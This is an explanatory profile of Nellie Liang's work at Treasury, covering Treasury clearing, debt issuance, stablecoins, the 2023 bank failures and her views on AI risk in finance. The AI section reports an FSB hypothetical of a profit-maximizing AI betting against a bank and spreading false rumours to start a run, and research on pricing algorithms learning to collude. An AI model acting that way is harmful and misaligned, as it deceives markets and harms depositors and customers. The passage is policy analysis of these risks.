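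The deadlines are now December 31, 2026 for purchases and sales of Treasury securities and June 30, 2027 for repos, according to the SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation*. Regulators have approved two new clearinghouses, run by CME and ICE, to compete with the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation. Liang and Zhu welcome the competition, but a dealer that borrows through one clearinghouse and lends through another cannot offset one loan against the other. EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) reported on October 30 that the SEC had also narrowed the rule by exempting certain repos with non-US counterparties and between affiliated firms.

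The other 2020 proposals have had mixed results. The Federal Reserve opened a standing repo facility in July 2021, but only to banks and primary dealers, a narrower group than Liang and Parkinson wanted. On some days in late 2025, dealers paid more to borrow in the market than the facility charged, mainly because they feared that using it would make them look weak. Around the same time, bank regulators cut the leverage requirement for the largest holding companies from 5 percent to between 3.5 and 4.25 percent, but did not exempt Treasury securities.

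Nobody seems to regard the problem as solved. Liang told Congress that dealers could not handle a repeat of the selling of March 2020 even with a better leverage ratio, because there is now much more debt. In November 2026 the president of the Cleveland Fed discussed at Brookings how the central bank should prepare to intervene again, the subject of *Lessons from a Burning River* (Hammack 2026).

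### The dispute over debt maturities

Liang's office also drew the most direct political attack of her term. Treasury can borrow for a few weeks or months by selling bills, or for years by selling notes and bonds. If it sells more bills and fewer bonds, investors have fewer long-term securities to buy, which tends to raise bond prices and lower long-term interest rates.

In July 2024 the economists Stephen Miran and Nouriel Roubini, writing for the investment firm Hudson Bay Capital, accused Treasury of selling more bills than normal to stimulate the economy while the Federal Reserve was trying to slow it. They estimated the excess at about $800 billion and said its effect was similar to a one-point cut in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They called the practice "activist Treasury issuance".

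Yellen denied any such strategy. Treasury said that it had increased its auctions of longer-term debt for three quarters in a row, and that bills are supposed to absorb sudden changes in how much the government needs to borrow. Liang later described the aim as keeping borrowing "regular and predictable" so that it costs the least over time.

The share of bills had risen above the 15 to 20 percent that Treasury's advisory committee had recommended. But the size of the stimulus depends on what share counts as normal, and the rise does not prove a motive. The conduct of Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, is some evidence against the charge. He had criticized her reliance on bills before taking office, but he kept auction sizes for longer-term debt unchanged throughout 2025. Bessent has since faced a similar complaint from Li (2026), who argues in *US Treasuries Are Heading Toward a Dangerous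 Turning Point* that his "Treasury Twist" would abandon predictable borrowing and make borrowing more expensive.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and backed by reserves. The danger is a run like the one Liang had studied in commercial paper. If an issuer has 100 one-dollar tokens outstanding but only $97 in reserves, the first 97 holders to redeem get a full dollar each and the last three get nothing, so everyone has a reason to redeem early. The issuer's forced sales of reserve assets can then spread losses to other investors.

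In November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, chaired by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, and two bank regulators recommended that Congress allow only insured banks to issue stablecoins. Banks already had supervisors, capital rules and access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. Liang led much of Treasury's work on stablecoins. She defended the recommendation before House and Senate committees in February 2022 and called legislation urgent. Neither she nor Yellen could put the recommendation into effect without Congress.

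Her old critic Pat Toomey, by then the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, was among those who objected to letting only banks issue stablecoins. Banks need heavy regulation because they use deposits to make risky loans. An issuer that holds only cash and short-term government debt doesn't make such loans, so opponents thought a bank-only rule would mainly protect banks from competition. This is a good argument about issuers with such safe reserves, but in 2022 no federal law required stablecoin issuers to hold them.

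Later events supported both sides' arguments. TerraUSD, which relied on a trading mechanism instead of safe reserves, collapsed in May 2022. In March 2023, the large stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion on deposit at Silicon Valley Bank. USDC's fall showed how fast holders would run, but the trouble had started at an insured bank.

Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, six months after Liang left office.

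| | 2021 recommendation | GENIUS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue | Insured banks only | Subsidiaries of insured banks, and other firms with federal or state approval |
| Reserves | Left to bank supervisors | At least $1 in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every $1 of tokens |
| Protection for holders | Bank supervision, with deposit insurance up to legal limits | No deposit insurance, but first claim on the reserves if the issuer fails |

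Congress accepted that stablecoins could suffer runs and needed federal rules, but rejected her solution. The reserve requirement addresses much of what worried the agencies in 2021. It also ties stablecoins more closely to the Treasury market, since an issuer facing a run would have to sell government debt or let it mature without buying more.

### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term Treasury and mortgage securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They closed Signature Bank in New York on March 12.

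The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally has to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for large depositors. The law allows an exception when this would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must support the exception, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president. Yellen approved it for both banks on March 12, and the FDIC protected all their depositors. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks against the full face value of their securities, with $25 billion from Treasury to cover possible losses. Liang advised Yellen and then explained the decisions to Congress.

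She testified on March 28 and 29 alongside officials from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. She argued that the government had stopped the panic from spreading and protected depositors without rescuing shareholders. Other banks, not taxpayers, would cover the cost through a special charge, which the FDIC later set at about $16 billion. She said the authorities would use the same tools again if they had to.

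Critics raised the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. If large depositors expect a rescue, they have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. The losses of the two banks' shareholders discourage owners from taking risks but give depositors no reason to be careful. Her assurance about using the tools again probably calmed people that month, but it made the longer-term problem worse by encouraging depositors to expect a rescue.

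One alternative is to make runs less dangerous in advance. Liang and Zhu cite research by Samuel Hanson and five co-authors, who argue that stricter liquidity rules, which would make banks keep more assets they can quickly turn into cash, could reduce the risks behind Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank's failure also supported the position Liang had taken with Parkinson in 2020. Treasury securities carry no real risk of default, but a bank that has to sell them early can still lose enough to fail. In early 2025 the six largest dealer banks held $1.08 trillion of Treasuries as investments, not counting those held for trading. Liang and Zhu therefore still oppose a full exemption from the leverage ratio, which is the only capital requirement that applies to Treasuries a bank says it will hold to maturity.

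## What did she say and do about artificial intelligence in finance?

While she ran Treasury's domestic finance office, Liang also chaired the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities at the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from early 2023 until early 2025. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities for the G20. The committee looks for weaknesses in the global financial system, much as her old office at the Federal Reserve did for the American one. It can warn governments about them, but FSB decisions are not binding.

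Artificial intelligence (AI) came up in both jobs. For years, banks had used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, to detect fraud and score borrowers. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they also began trying generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Officials had to decide whether existing rules could cover it or it needed its own.

### The Paris speech

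Liang gave her fullest account of AI in finance on May 22, 2024, at a Paris roundtable that the FSB ran with the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *AI in Finance Roundtable Agenda* (2024) lists her as keynote speaker and as both Treasury under secretary and committee chair. The FSB published her remarks on June 4.

According to *FSB’s Liang speaks on AI in finance* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, Liang said financial firms could use AI to automate back-office work, answer customers through chatbots and inform their trading strategies. She thought AI's strength was handling amounts and kinds of information that people could not practically analyze. She said governments could also use it to spot anomalies in data and detect fraud and illicit finance.

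She expected generative AI to change finance further, but the FSB (2024) wrote in its summary of the roundtable that regulated firms were still mostly experimenting with generative AI to make their operations more efficient.

Her main concern was model risk, the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. XBRL International's *FSB highlights importance of data quality in AI for financial stability* (2024) reports that she particularly emphasized poor data. Suppose a lender trains a model only on loans from years when house prices were rising. Few of those borrowers defaulted, so the model will rate similar applicants as safe even just before a downturn. A better algorithm won't help much, because the data don't include a downturn.

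Errors are harder to measure with generative AI. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but it is harder to calculate an error rate for text, some of which may sound confident but be false.

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Liang's speech on a related problem, which is that people set an AI system's objectives in advance but find it hard to specify every legal and ethical limit that should apply. In the FSB's hypothetical example, a system told to maximize profit bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false rumors to start a run. The FSB had better evidence for collusion, citing research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge higher prices without communicating with each other. Liang had studied a similar question about pricing in the breakfast cereal industry.

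Liang also warned that AI could create or strengthen links between financial firms. This can happen when they depend on the same supplier or when their models react to events in the same way. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) gives an example from before generative AI, the stock market crash of October 1987. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", an automated strategy that sold as prices fell to limit losses. Their combined sales pushed prices down and set off more sales.

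The same danger exists in lending. Ten banks might each use a credit model with a 5 percent chance of going badly wrong in a given year. If the banks built their models separately and the errors are unrelated, the models will almost never all fail in the same year. If the banks all rent the same model, it will fail for all ten about once in twenty years. An examiner visiting any single bank would find the same 5 percent risk in both cases.

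The other risks she raised, privacy and bias, mostly affect individuals. AI gives firms a reason to collect more personal data and watch customers more closely. A model that learns from past lending decisions can also repeat past discrimination. Removing race from the data may not prevent this, since an address or a shopping pattern can indicate race.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Liang said that rules on model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection could address these risks, but that regulators would still have to check whether AI created new risks that required changes to the rules.

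Starting with the existing rules is reasonable. Under guidance from 2011, US supervisors expected banks to validate their models, check the data and compare predictions with results. Supervisors also expected banks to manage third-party risk, the risk of relying on an outside supplier, by investigating suppliers before signing a contract and monitoring them afterwards. A bank therefore cannot excuse a bad decision by saying it bought the software. Discrimination in lending is illegal whether an employee or a program rejects the applicant.

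These rules work less well when a bank is responsible for a model it can only partly inspect. Training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most financial firms, so they generally adapt one from a technology company. The FSB points out that this company may not disclose its training data, and that independent experts who can challenge a very complex model are hard to find.

Even some defenders of the existing rules want them updated. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, cites Liang's speech in support of keeping the model risk framework, but also asks regulators to clarify what banks should document, how they should evaluate generative models and which controls are adequate. Google sells AI to banks, so it has an interest in familiar rules.

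The larger problem is that most of these rules apply to one firm at a time. All ten banks in the example could pass their examinations and still fail together. Liang spent much of her career on this kind of problem, so it is a little surprising that her main regulatory answer relied so heavily on firm-level rules. But she named links between firms as a threat to financial stability, and her call to look for gaps left room for other measures.

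Two other officials suggested what those measures might be on June 6, at a conference described in US Treasury's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* describes opportunities and significant risks, including many firms relying on the same data and models. Yellen proposed scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms work through possible future events to find weak points. Such an exercise can cover several firms reacting at the same time, unlike an examination of one bank's model.

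Michael Hsu, who supervised national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency, was more concerned with who is responsible for the damage when an AI system goes wrong (Hsu, 2024, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*). He wanted a "shared responsibility" model like the one in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer divide security duties. According to GRC Report's *Top Bank Regulator Hsu Outlines 'Shared Responsibility' Framework to Govern AI Risks*, he asked the new US AI Safety Institute to work on a version that would cover infrastructure, data and models.

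Hsu's proposal would have covered the suppliers, whose oversight Liang's approach mostly left to their customers. But nobody had yet written the framework, and Hsu could only suggest ways to enforce it, such as an industry body, a scheme for sharing liability or coordination through FSOC. Liang's approach had the practical advantage of using existing rules that supervisors knew how to apply.

### What Treasury published

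Treasury put out three documents on AI in finance during 2024. They collected information and made recommendations, but none of them created a rule.

The first, on March 27, was a report on cybersecurity that President Biden had requested in his executive order on AI the previous October. In a statement carried by PYMNTS, Liang said AI was "redefining cybersecurity and fraud" in financial services. The report found a widening gap between large institutions, which could build their own AI systems, and small ones, which might have to depend on outside suppliers. Small banks also see fewer frauds than large ones, so they have less of their own data for training systems to detect fraud.

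Treasury told firms to manage these risks in line with existing laws and guidance. Mintz's *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud* (2024) lists Treasury's other recommendations, including a common vocabulary for AI, more research on explaining what algorithms do, and action on the shortage of skilled staff. Treasury also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to expand its voluntary AI risk framework to cover finance more directly.

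In June Treasury asked the public about the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in finance, as Markets Media's *US Treasury Requests Information on AI Use in Finance* (2024) reported. The request covered far more than banks, and US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, which followed in December, defines the firms concerned to include insurers, asset managers, brokers, money transmitters and financial technology companies.

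Treasury received 103 comment letters, from financial firms, consumer groups, technology providers and others. It concluded that AI use was growing and could broaden opportunities, but could also amplify risks to privacy, risks of bias and risks from outside suppliers. US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* sets out five recommendations:

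- governments, regulators and firms should keep working together on consistent standards;
- officials should study gaps in the rules and possible harm to consumers;
- financial regulators should look for improvements to risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect;
- government and industry should share information and develop data standards;
- firms should check that each use of AI complies with existing law before deploying it, and check again periodically.

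The last item places the largest demand on firms, but they already had a duty to obey the law. Overall, the list is close to what Liang had said in Paris, which was to apply the existing rules and keep looking for gaps.

She left office about a month later. Treasury kept working on AI under Scott Bessent but put more emphasis on getting firms to adopt it. In US Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), which covers four roundtables with industry, Bessent said the countries that deploy AI most effectively would shape the next era of growth.

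### How her assessment has held up

The FSB published its own report on AI on November 14, 2024, while Liang still chaired the vulnerabilities committee. It singled out four weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poor control of models and data. It concluded, much as Liang did, that existing policy frameworks dealt with many of the problems but more work might be necessary.

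The FSB said that AI could make markets more varied rather than more uniform if it led to more tailored investment strategies, and that firms using language models only to draft documents or find information would probably have little effect on markets. It also pointed out that switching off automated trading systems as a precaution can make market stress worse if many firms do it at once.

Authorities needed data to tell which of these effects was stronger. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB concluded that monitoring was still at an early stage.

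| Weakness | How it could cause wider harm | What the authorities monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | A failure at one provider disrupts many firms | Many asked firms about outside AI models, but only a few asked how critical AI applications were |
| Similar models and data | Firms trade, lend or set prices in the same way | Only a few collected relevant data |
| Cyberattacks | AI helps attackers and gives them new systems to target | Many collected data on cyber incidents in general |
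| Poor control of models and data | Firms cannot find or correct errors, especially in a crisis | Many asked about governance, but few had issued guidance specific to AI models |

The second row is the most worrying for Liang's position, because supervision of individual firms is least likely to catch that problem and authorities knew the least about it. Seventeen months after she told regulators to check for new risks, many still could not do so properly. They had some time, because financial firms were still cautious and apparently made limited use of generative AI in critical functions. Cheaper models that anyone could download had also given firms more choice of supplier, but large technology companies increasingly provided both the models and the computing infrastructure.

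On June 10, 2026, the FSB proposed sound practices for financial firms adopting AI. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* counts twelve, which begin with board oversight and include adding AI to a firm's existing risk management. This is broadly the approach Liang favored. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry group, generally supported it. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to make clearer that firms could use their existing frameworks, and not to turn the practices into detailed supervisory requirements. GFMA's members would bear the cost of stricter rules, so its support does not show that the approach is safe.

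By 2026, firms were already using agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight) in fraud detection and customer service. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards, including for these systems. Checking a model before deployment may reveal less about a system that can choose its own sequence of actions.

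The FSB also said it had not designed the practices specifically for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Less than three months later, on August 31, the FSB (2026) released a letter, mainly about those models, from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, was particularly worried about cyber risk. He wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks and their critical suppliers to be resilient, which existing rules on third-party risk can help with. He also asked authorities to support the safe release of the models. That goes beyond the rules Liang relied on in Paris, because a bank supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model but normally has no say in whether an AI company releases it.

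Liang seems to have made no major public statement on AI since leaving office, and her later writing has mostly been about the Treasury market. Others have taken up the concern about links between firms. In a November 16 speech covered in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that traders might rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was very fast even though people still had to decide for themselves to move their money.
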